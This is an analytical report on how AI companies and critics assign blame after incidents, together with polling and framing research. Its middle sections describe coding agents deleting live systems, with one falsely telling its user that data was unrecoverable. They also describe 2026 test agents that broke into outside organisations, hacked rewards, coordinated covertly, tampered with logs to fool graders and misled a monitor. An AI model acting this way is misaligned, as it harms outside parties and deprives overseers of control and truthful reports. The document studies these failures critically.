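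The users who typed those requests were to blame, and some had probably committed crimes. But the harm was not rare. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many of the images showed real people who had not agreed to them. X first restricted image generation to paying customers, then announced in mid-January that it had blocked Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. X took about two weeks to add a safeguard that it could have had at launch, so this misuse was foreseeable and preventable.

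### Two coding agents that deleted things

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and one service was down for 13 hours. Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that the interruption had affected a single cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and that no customers had enquired about it.

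Amazon was right about the scale, and it had a reasonable point about permissions, since an agent can't delete a live system if it isn't allowed to. But "user error" usually describes a customer's mistake, and this user was an Amazon engineer running Amazon's agent under Amazon's access rules. The fault in the permissions also doesn't rule out a fault in the agent. Tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, but so would a less drastic repair, which most human engineers with the same access presumably would have chosen. Amazon afterwards required a second person to approve access to live systems, so it treated the problem as one of organisation as well as individual carelessness.

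In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an app. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, though he could have argued that a careful developer would not give an experimental agent access to live data. Masad also announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, which protects even careless customers.

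Replit risked relatively little by being candid. Lemkin recovered his data, although the agent had wrongly told him he couldn't, and he had already described the episode to a large audience. OpenAI faces claims over deaths, and an equally frank statement could be worth millions to the plaintiffs. The contrast between the two companies therefore reflects their legal risks at least as much as their honesty.

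### OpenAI on its sycophantic update

OpenAI has also admitted to a design failure of its own. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and users quickly noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and on 2 May published a long explanation of what had gone wrong:

1. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores for good answers. The update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
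2. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The new signal weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check.
3. OpenAI's standard tests showed nothing wrong because none of them measured sycophancy.
4. In a trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.
5. OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers and released the update. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," it wrote.

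OpenAI's account goes much further than xAI's account of July 2025, because OpenAI explained a decision as well as a defect. It said who had raised doubts and why it had overruled them. Based on that explanation, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

Critics think the problem began before the update. Plaintiffs in seven suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released the original GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). OpenAI's admission doesn't prove this, because it concerned a version that was available for only a few days and appeared two weeks after Adam Raine died. The admission does show that training a chatbot to please its users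 can make it flatter them, and that OpenAI had no test for this almost a year after GPT-4o's release.

### How many people a rare failure can affect

Developers who blame misuse are sometimes right. Some users work hard to defeat safeguards, and they share their methods online. A company could stop more of them by making its chatbot refuse anything to do with violence or suicide, but the chatbot would then also refuse to help novelists, nurses and worried parents. It might also turn away suicidal people who have told nobody else. Some of these people may be alive because a chatbot pointed them to help.

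It is also very hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a particular death. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide kill themselves each year. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If they were typical of the world's population, which is only roughly true, the expected number of suicides among them would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

About 72,000 users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered their suicide rate by 1 percent, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths. Nobody could see that change in national statistics, just as nobody could have found one or two extra cancers around Three Mile Island. A grieving family may be right that a chatbot caused a death, but they can't prove it just by showing that the death followed long conversations with the chatbot.

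Companies sometimes go on to suggest that a rare problem is a small one, which doesn't follow. In the same October post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and it described conversations of this kind as extremely rare. As a number of people, that is:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week

Most of these people were presumably already in distress when they came to ChatGPT, so they are not its victims. But if its replies made matters worse for one in 1,000 of them (an invented figure), that would be 1,200 people every week. OpenAI could still truthfully say that this affected fewer than one user in 600,000.

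The post also reported that OpenAI had tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The latest version responded as intended 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous one. The remaining 9 percent should not be applied to all 1.2 million people, because OpenAI had chosen the test conversations for their difficulty. But the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 percent when the company changed the model and kept the conversations the same, so at least some of the failures were due to the model's design, whatever the users had done.

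### What incident databases show

Individual cases can't show how often developers are responsible, so some researchers use public databases of news reports about AI incidents. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) found 286 workplace incidents among 1,256. They asked 202 workers which traits they wanted an AI system to have for particular tasks, such as being practical or imaginative. An AI model then judged whether the system in each incident had shown the opposite trait, and whether the incident would still have happened without that trait. By this measure, a mismatch between the system's traits and what workers wanted caused 83 percent of the incidents the researchers could analyse.

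The researchers also asked 197 developers which traits they would choose. In 74 percent of the mismatched tasks, developers favoured the trait that had caused the trouble, which the researchers took as a sign that developers might be responsible. Developers tended to put speed and efficiency ahead of precision and clear explanations.

The 74 percent figure is some evidence against treating user error as the usual cause. But the developers surveyed had not built the systems that failed, so their answers show what developers in general prefer, not what any company decided. A lawyer who cites a chatbot's invented cases in a filing without checking them has also made a mistake, even if the chatbot was too prone to fabrication for legal work.

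Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents and could compare 1,901 of them with the risk warnings to investors that companies had filed with the SEC before and after. For half of these incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. That share fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. When they had already warned of the risk, they usually left the warning unchanged or revised it in general terms.

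Many of these omissions were probably legal, because securities law is meant to protect investors. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They had not disclosed it for 42 percent of fraud and scam cases. Most of those cases involved misuse by a user or an outsider, and the researchers suggest that the victims bore the losses and the company rarely did. If they are right, a company that succeeds in blaming misuse also has less reason to warn anyone about it.

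These figures depend on what journalists choose to report. AI models did most of the sorting, though human checks largely matched their results. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

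## The dispute over AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their AI agents could hack when the agents broke into other organisations' computers, which had nothing to do with the tests. Developers could usually blame a user when a chatbot or coding tool failed, but the two companies couldn't do so here because no customer was involved.

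### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, 898 tasks in which an AI model must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The company had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, took passwords and copied private data. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own.

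All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the contractor Irregular. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it then broke into an unrelated organisation's machine.
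- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It went looking online, broke into another organisation's systems, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

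### From "hyperfocused" to "warning shot"

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. It admitted that it had deliberately left safeguards off, and one of its listed remedies mentioned a need to strengthen the models' alignment. But it didn't call the models' behaviour misaligned. "Hyperfocused" makes the behaviour sound like a good quality taken too far.

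OpenAI also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate but flattering, because the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and concerned the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. By the end of the month, Fortune (2026) reported, security researchers and executives were pressing the company to publish more.

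The company was much franker on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It described the agents' actions as misaligned and identified four patterns behind them:

- Reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating.
- Persistence. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.
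- Unauthorised communication between agents that were supposed to be separate.
- Taking on other agents' goals. One agent paused because its task didn't cover attacking a real company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as if it had received permission.

OpenAI gave a system-failure explanation for some of this, tracing it to its own training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data they shouldn't have, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it.

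### The warnings before the attack

The technical report that OpenAI published on the same day describes several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the software store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
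- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the store, investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI patched and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board by the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the first board or understand its importance. If so, the warnings had reached the organisation but not the people in charge, a distinction that Boin and colleagues draw for governments. Even without knowing about the board, the leaders had reason for caution, because the July investigation had found a serious break-in to OpenAI's own research systems.

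OpenAI's blog post of 26 August says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report of the same day says they "could have". The blog post's wording is an admission that OpenAI ought to have responded earlier, not just that it had the opportunity. Nobody outside the company knows whether the difference was deliberate, but it could matter in the lawsuits over the incident.

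The technical report also presents the incident as an edge case, "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. None of these was unusual at OpenAI by July. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software store.

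### What METR and Redwood found

The outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had worked out a cheat that could produce the right code for any task. They kept going because they assumed a grader would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this grader. OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks.

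The agents already had a solution and were looking for a way to make it seem legitimate, which is more worrying than hyperfocus. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7 percent managed to fake some of the results in them, apparently as small tests. They wrote about fooling the automated grader, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless OpenAI means logs that are separate from those transcripts.

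The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it.

Some agents also volunteered to help the others by running experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, which an agent pursuing only its assigned task would not have done. One went ahead after another agent had told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath".

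Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the message board. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI to read most of the records, and they warned that its summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### Anthropic's explanation in July

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that Claude, having been told it was offline, took the real systems it encountered for part of the exercise and attacked them as the exercise required. Anthropic said its case differed from OpenAI's because Claude had used an open connection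 instead of breaking out, Anthropic had found the incidents itself, and its newest model had stopped on its own.

The argument was reasonable, and Anthropic admitted that the line between the two kinds of failure wasn't sharp. But the same post contained evidence against the argument. In all four runs of its test, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

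Anthropic had partly changed its position by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". On 9 September it withdrew the July judgment. It now thought Claude had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

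It also admitted that it had been wrong in July to make strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Accident investigators check an operator's account against other evidence, and a model's written reasoning deserves at least as much caution. One of Anthropic's automated monitors had the same problem. When researchers ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it treated the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing was real. After they removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

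### The experiments behind the change

Anthropic said in July that Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. If so, stronger evidence that the systems were real should have made it stop. Researchers tested this by resampling. They cut off the record of the incident at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had it continue from there many times.

When signs that the internet was real were added just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it acted outside the test in about 45 percent of reruns with or without those signs, so its stated belief about whether the target was real can't have been the main reason it carried on.

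One result partly supports the July account. When researchers inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. It continued when the danger was very likely and stopped only when it was certain of the danger, which most people would call reckless in a human.

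Researchers also tested directly for bias by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the attack. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had said so about only 1 percent during the incident. The model could evidently interpret the results correctly, but did so far less often once it was committed to a plan.

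With Opus 4.7 the difficulty was permission. Asked during reruns, the model said in 89 percent of cases that the company was real, but also said in 75 percent that it had authorisation to attack it. When researchers then asked who had given that authorisation, it always conceded that its actions weren't permitted. They also edited the record at the moment it found the company:

| What researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still acted on the company's system |
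|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 percent |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67 percent |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23 percent |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0 percent |

In July, Anthropic suggested that newer models behaved better, mostly because the research model had stopped by itself. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It might have stopped later, but the original outcome looks like luck and is therefore weak evidence. Anthropic has since found better evidence. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

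The experiments have limits. Each rerun starts partway through an attack, so the model may be continuing what it finds in the record, and other AI models graded most of the results. Using tools for reading a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but considered that evidence weak. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. The finding that stronger evidence didn't stop Mythos 5 is more reliable because it depends on what the model did.

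### Whether "rogue AI" is an excuse

Outsiders began arguing about OpenAI's explanation within two days of its first statement. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the models' supposed autonomy a "convenient framing". She argued that it let OpenAI escape responsibility for neglecting basic engineering and made its models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools said that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the system had "followed specific instructions".

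In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) focused on the boasting in OpenAI's apology, which she wrote "doubles as an advertisement" for a product so advanced that it hacked a real company by accident. She pointed out that OpenAI had even enrolled the company in a programme that gives security teams access to its models.

The charges of evading blame and of boasting go together, because if nobody could have contained a machine, the machine is impressive and its escape is nobody's fault. In Stone's terms, OpenAI would be presenting a mechanical story, in which people built the thing that did the harm, as if it were an accidental one.

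OpenAI's July statement reads partly like publicity, since it mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other companies to apply for access. But a claim that flatters a company can still be true, and Klonick didn't suggest that OpenAI had staged the attack. She quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who rudely rejected the idea that it was a marketing pitch. The August account was poor publicity, because OpenAI admitted in it that staff had missed warnings and that its largest planned training run was on hold.

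Other experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far from what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the attack was "almost entirely self-directed". After the August reports, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

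The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Nobody has shown that any of these models went rogue in the sense of developing malicious goals of its own, but they did harmful things that no person had told them to do. The claim that OpenAI's agents followed instructions was a fair guess in July, when the company had revealed little about its prompts, but Wijk and colleagues later found that the prompts ruled out the methods the agents used. Woodward's description fits Anthropic's incidents better, because Claude had instructions to break into something and nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

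Klonick concluded that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That is true of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI did have a barrier, but it was weak, and its agents got out through a flaw that the maker of the software store hadn't known about. OpenAI had less excuse for relying on that barrier after 5 July, because agents had already broken into the same software.

### Negligence and misalignment together

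Critics who blame the company and researchers who blame the model's behaviour often write as if only one side could be right. One can test that assumption by changing either the company's conduct or the model's behaviour while keeping the other the same.

Better precautions would probably have prevented the harm even with the same models. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. Both companies' accounts therefore support Khlaaf's complaint about basic engineering.

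Different models would probably have behaved better with the same precautions. Anthropic ran eight of its models through a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them attacked. A version of Claude that researchers had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38 percent of runs. The simulation had easy, planted weaknesses and can't reproduce the real event, but the results suggest that a model's training affects whether it will attack.

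The two explanations also overlap, because a model's bad habits can come from its developer's decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks that couldn't be completed, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Anthropic released the other version, largely because employees found it much more usable, and now says that removing those tasks was a mistake that probably made the model less well aligned. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways the company hadn't intended.

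For this reason, "the model was misaligned" is a weak excuse for an AI company, much as "the brakes were faulty" is for a car maker. Babcock and Wilcox could blame the crew at Three Mile Island because the crew worked for another company, but OpenAI and Anthropic had made the models that acted as operators. The courts must decide whether either company was legally negligent, but the evidence of misalignment does not clear them.

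The emphasis still matters because it points to different reforms. Klonick worried that talk of runaway machines would lead Congress to require an emergency off switch, when it should require incident reports, audits of test environments and liability for harm to outsiders. Those measures would have dealt with much of what went wrong at both companies. But tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest they would not be enough alone. The institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's hacking tests. According to Anthropic, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake doesn't explain the incident. Many useful agents need internet access, so their developers can't keep them all offline.

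Better alignment isn't enough either, since developers can't yet reliably tell whether they have achieved it. Anthropic's pre-release checks didn't reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

### How unusual the conditions were

Anthropic still maintains that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it has provided counts to support this claim. It first searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar severity.

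Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

A low count may also mean only that the conditions were rare. In simulated software jobs that an agent couldn't finish without probing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, although no one had asked it to hack anything. Mythos 5.1 never tried. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because Anthropic designed the situations to provoke bad behaviour and a model could correctly recognise them as simulations.

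But agents will often get tasks they can't complete, since servers go down and instructions contain mistakes. Most of the attacks at both companies began when an agent got stuck. In one of its reruns, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the test environment had failed. The model gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

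## What polls and experiments show about the effect of these explanations

Most people will decide who was at fault in an incident after hearing a short account of it, without reading about Anthropic's reruns or its count of test records. Psychologists can study that decision by changing the account. Carro and Lagnado (2026) did this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using an invented crime in which a widely used AI model hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user.

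### Who people blame when an AI robs a bank

The researchers recruited British and American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read one version of the story and rated each party in it, including the AI, from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. Participants rated each party separately, so they could give both the user and the AI a 90.

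In the main experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions. The average ratings were:

| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money quickly, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The user mentioned needing funds, and the AI chose both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

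The misuse frame should therefore persuade many people when a user really did ask for the crime, but far fewer when the user made an innocent request and the AI chose a harmful way to fulfil it. Even so, people rated the user's blame in the third version at nearly half the maximum, although he had only talked about his political plans. A company may benefit somewhat from blaming a user even when the user did little wrong.

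People also judged humans more harshly than AI for the same act. In another experiment, the AI ordered a person to hack the bank and the person obeyed. Participants rated the person's causal role at about 83 and the AI's at about 57. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see a machine as less free to refuse.

A fourth experiment, with 160 new participants, added the AI's developer. In one version, the user asked for the crime, and the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause as the user. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants then considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's ratings, but the drop was significant only when the user hadn't asked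 for a crime. The AI's ratings were almost unchanged.

Participants rated the developer's causal role and blame almost the same in both versions. This suggests that people can blame a criminal user without excusing a careless developer, which is a problem for companies that rely on the misuse frame. But the developer was careless in both versions, so the experiment can't show how people would judge one that had tested its product properly and acted on the results.

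There is also some doubt about why the user's ratings fell. The researchers compared separately recruited groups, with average ages of 38 and 46. In a fifth experiment, they left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The innocent user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, so some of the effect may come from having more parties to rate, whoever they are. Participants in every version also read that investigators had confirmed the facts, whereas after a real incident the company and its critics dispute them and people have to decide whom to believe.

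### Denials, apologies and early disclosure

Other researchers have tested companies' statements directly. The wording of an apology made a large difference in Robbennolt's experiment on settlement offers, but effects on a company's reputation tend to be smaller. Ma and Zhan (2016) combined the results of many studies in *Effects of Attributed Responsibility and Response Strategies on Organizational Reputation*. They found a correlation of roughly −0.5 between how responsible people held a company for a crisis and how highly they thought of it. The correlation between reputation and using the response that crisis researchers recommend, such as an apology when the company is clearly at fault, was only about 0.2.

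Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. Responsibility accounts for about a quarter of the differences in reputation, and the choice of response for about 4 percent. Companies may therefore be right to put more effort into disputing the cause than into improving the apology. But some of the larger correlation probably arises because people who already dislike a company are quicker to blame it.

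Denial can work, but it is risky. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. If the accusation was of not knowing the rules, an apology restored more trust than a denial. If the accusation was of deliberate cheating, denial worked better, presumably because people forgive a mistake more readily than dishonesty. But when later evidence proved the accountant guilty, people trusted those who had apologised more than those who had denied it. A company that denies misconduct may therefore end up less trusted than if it had apologised, should emails disclosed in a lawsuit contradict it.

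An excuse, which admits the harm but blames something outside the company's control, may be less useful than executives think. In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Lee, Peterson and Tiedens examined 21 years of annual reports from 14 companies. Companies that blamed poor results on their own decisions had higher share prices a year later than those that blamed outside forces. Investors may have taken the admissions as a sign that managers were in control, but mistakes are also easier to admit when the business is basically healthy. Marcus and Goodman found that investors preferred defensive statements after accidents, so companies may need to explain accidents differently from poor results.

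Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation is the first to reveal its own bad news. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people considered a company more credible if it had disclosed a crisis itself, and that those who found it credible thought the crisis less severe. Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis Response and Crisis Timing Strategies*, found that a company that spoke first could protect its reputation with plain information, while one that others had exposed needed to do more, such as apologise. By this logic, Anthropic, which found and reported its own break-ins, should have gained more than OpenAI, which identified its agents only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

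### Competing frames and fading effects

Experiments on framing usually show people only one frame, which exaggerates how much any company can achieve on its own. Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political topics in *Real, but Limited* (2022) and found that frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and almost none on behaviour.

The effects shrink further when people hear competing explanations. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing arguments about limits on urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. They classed the arguments as strong or weak by asking other people beforehand which were persuasive. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one twice, and two strong arguments roughly cancelled each other out. Repeating "user error" is therefore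 unlikely to help a company much if people also hear a more persuasive explanation from its critics.

The order matters too, because companies usually speak first and investigators report months later. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman showed people opposing messages days or weeks apart. Most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who formed a considered opinion while reading the first message tended to keep that opinion. A company's early account may therefore last longest among the people who followed the story most closely.

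Few experimenters follow people for long. *Getting Real* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2011) still found an effect two weeks after people read a single news article. That is a long time for one article to have an effect, but disputes over disasters can last much longer. Judge Barbier ruled on BP's negligence more than four years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

People can also keep relying on a false explanation after it has been corrected. Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire, including a report that someone had carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later message said the closet had been empty. Many people still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did so if the message also offered another cause, such as arson. This supports the idea that critics need their own explanation, not just objections. But the lasting effect is small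 on average, with a remaining correlation of about 0.05 when Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of corrected misinformation. Everyone in those studies saw the correction, which is not true of people who read only the first day's headlines.

### Opinion before and after three disasters

Polls show what experiments can't, which is how opinion changes over years in people who hear many accounts of a real event. CBS News asked Americans about new nuclear plants several times from 1977, and the Pew Research Center asked about offshore drilling and Facebook use:

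| Share of American adults who ... | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve of building more nuclear plants | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) | 34% (1986), 57% (2008) |
| favour more offshore drilling | 63% (February 2010) | 44% (June 2010) | 57% (March 2011), 65% (March 2012) |
| use Facebook | 68% (January 2018) | 69% (early 2019) | 69% (2021) |

Support for nuclear power fell sharply between polls taken before and after Three Mile Island, but the accident can't account for the whole drop. In Harris polls, opposition to new plants had already grown from 19 percent in 1975 to 31 percent in autumn 1978. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* reports that 58 percent of Americans were willing to have a nuclear plant in their community in 1971 and only 28 percent were by 1980, but public opinion had been turning throughout the decade. The newspaper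 blames alarming news coverage for much of the fear.

After an initial drop, support for new plants recovered somewhat in the months following the accident, then fell again after the Kemeny Commission's report put the accident back in the news. The low figure for 1986 followed Chernobyl, and by 2008 a majority approved again. Approval dropped to 43 percent in March 2011, just after the Fukushima disaster. In 2025, 61 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy in response to a slightly different Gallup question. The industry's insistence that nobody had died at Three Mile Island did not prevent a long period of opposition, though the opposition was not permanent.

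Support for offshore drilling recovered much faster. It was lowest in June 2010, when oil was still pouring into the Gulf and BP had been blaming Transocean for two months. Within two years it was slightly above its level before the spill. BP's explanation is only one possible reason for the recovery. Engineers had plugged the well, television had stopped showing pictures of oily birds, and petrol had risen from less than $3 a gallon to nearly $4, which gave people a reason to want more oil. The question was also about drilling in general, so people could support it and still despise BP.

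The Cambridge Analytica scandal damaged trust in Facebook. The Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, asked Facebook users whether they thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information. In 2017, 79 percent agreed. A week after the story broke in March 2018, only 27 percent did. In April, after Zuckerberg had apologised in newspaper advertisements and testified to Congress, the figure was 28 percent. The apologies may have stopped trust from falling further, but they didn't restore it within a month. Use of Facebook did not fall, perhaps because people's friends were there.

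### American opinion on AI in 2026

Many Americans were already concerned about AI when OpenAI said on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In Pew Research Center polls, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023. It then hardly changed, and was 52 percent again in late June 2026.

Answers to other questions have changed more recently. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 to 39 percent in a year, though it had been 40 percent in 2023. Semafor reported this result on 29 July in *Americans see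 AI more negatively, poll finds*, so most respondents had probably answered before OpenAI's statement.

Poll results differ partly because the polls offer different answer choices. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and notes that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, as 37 percent did in the June poll. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

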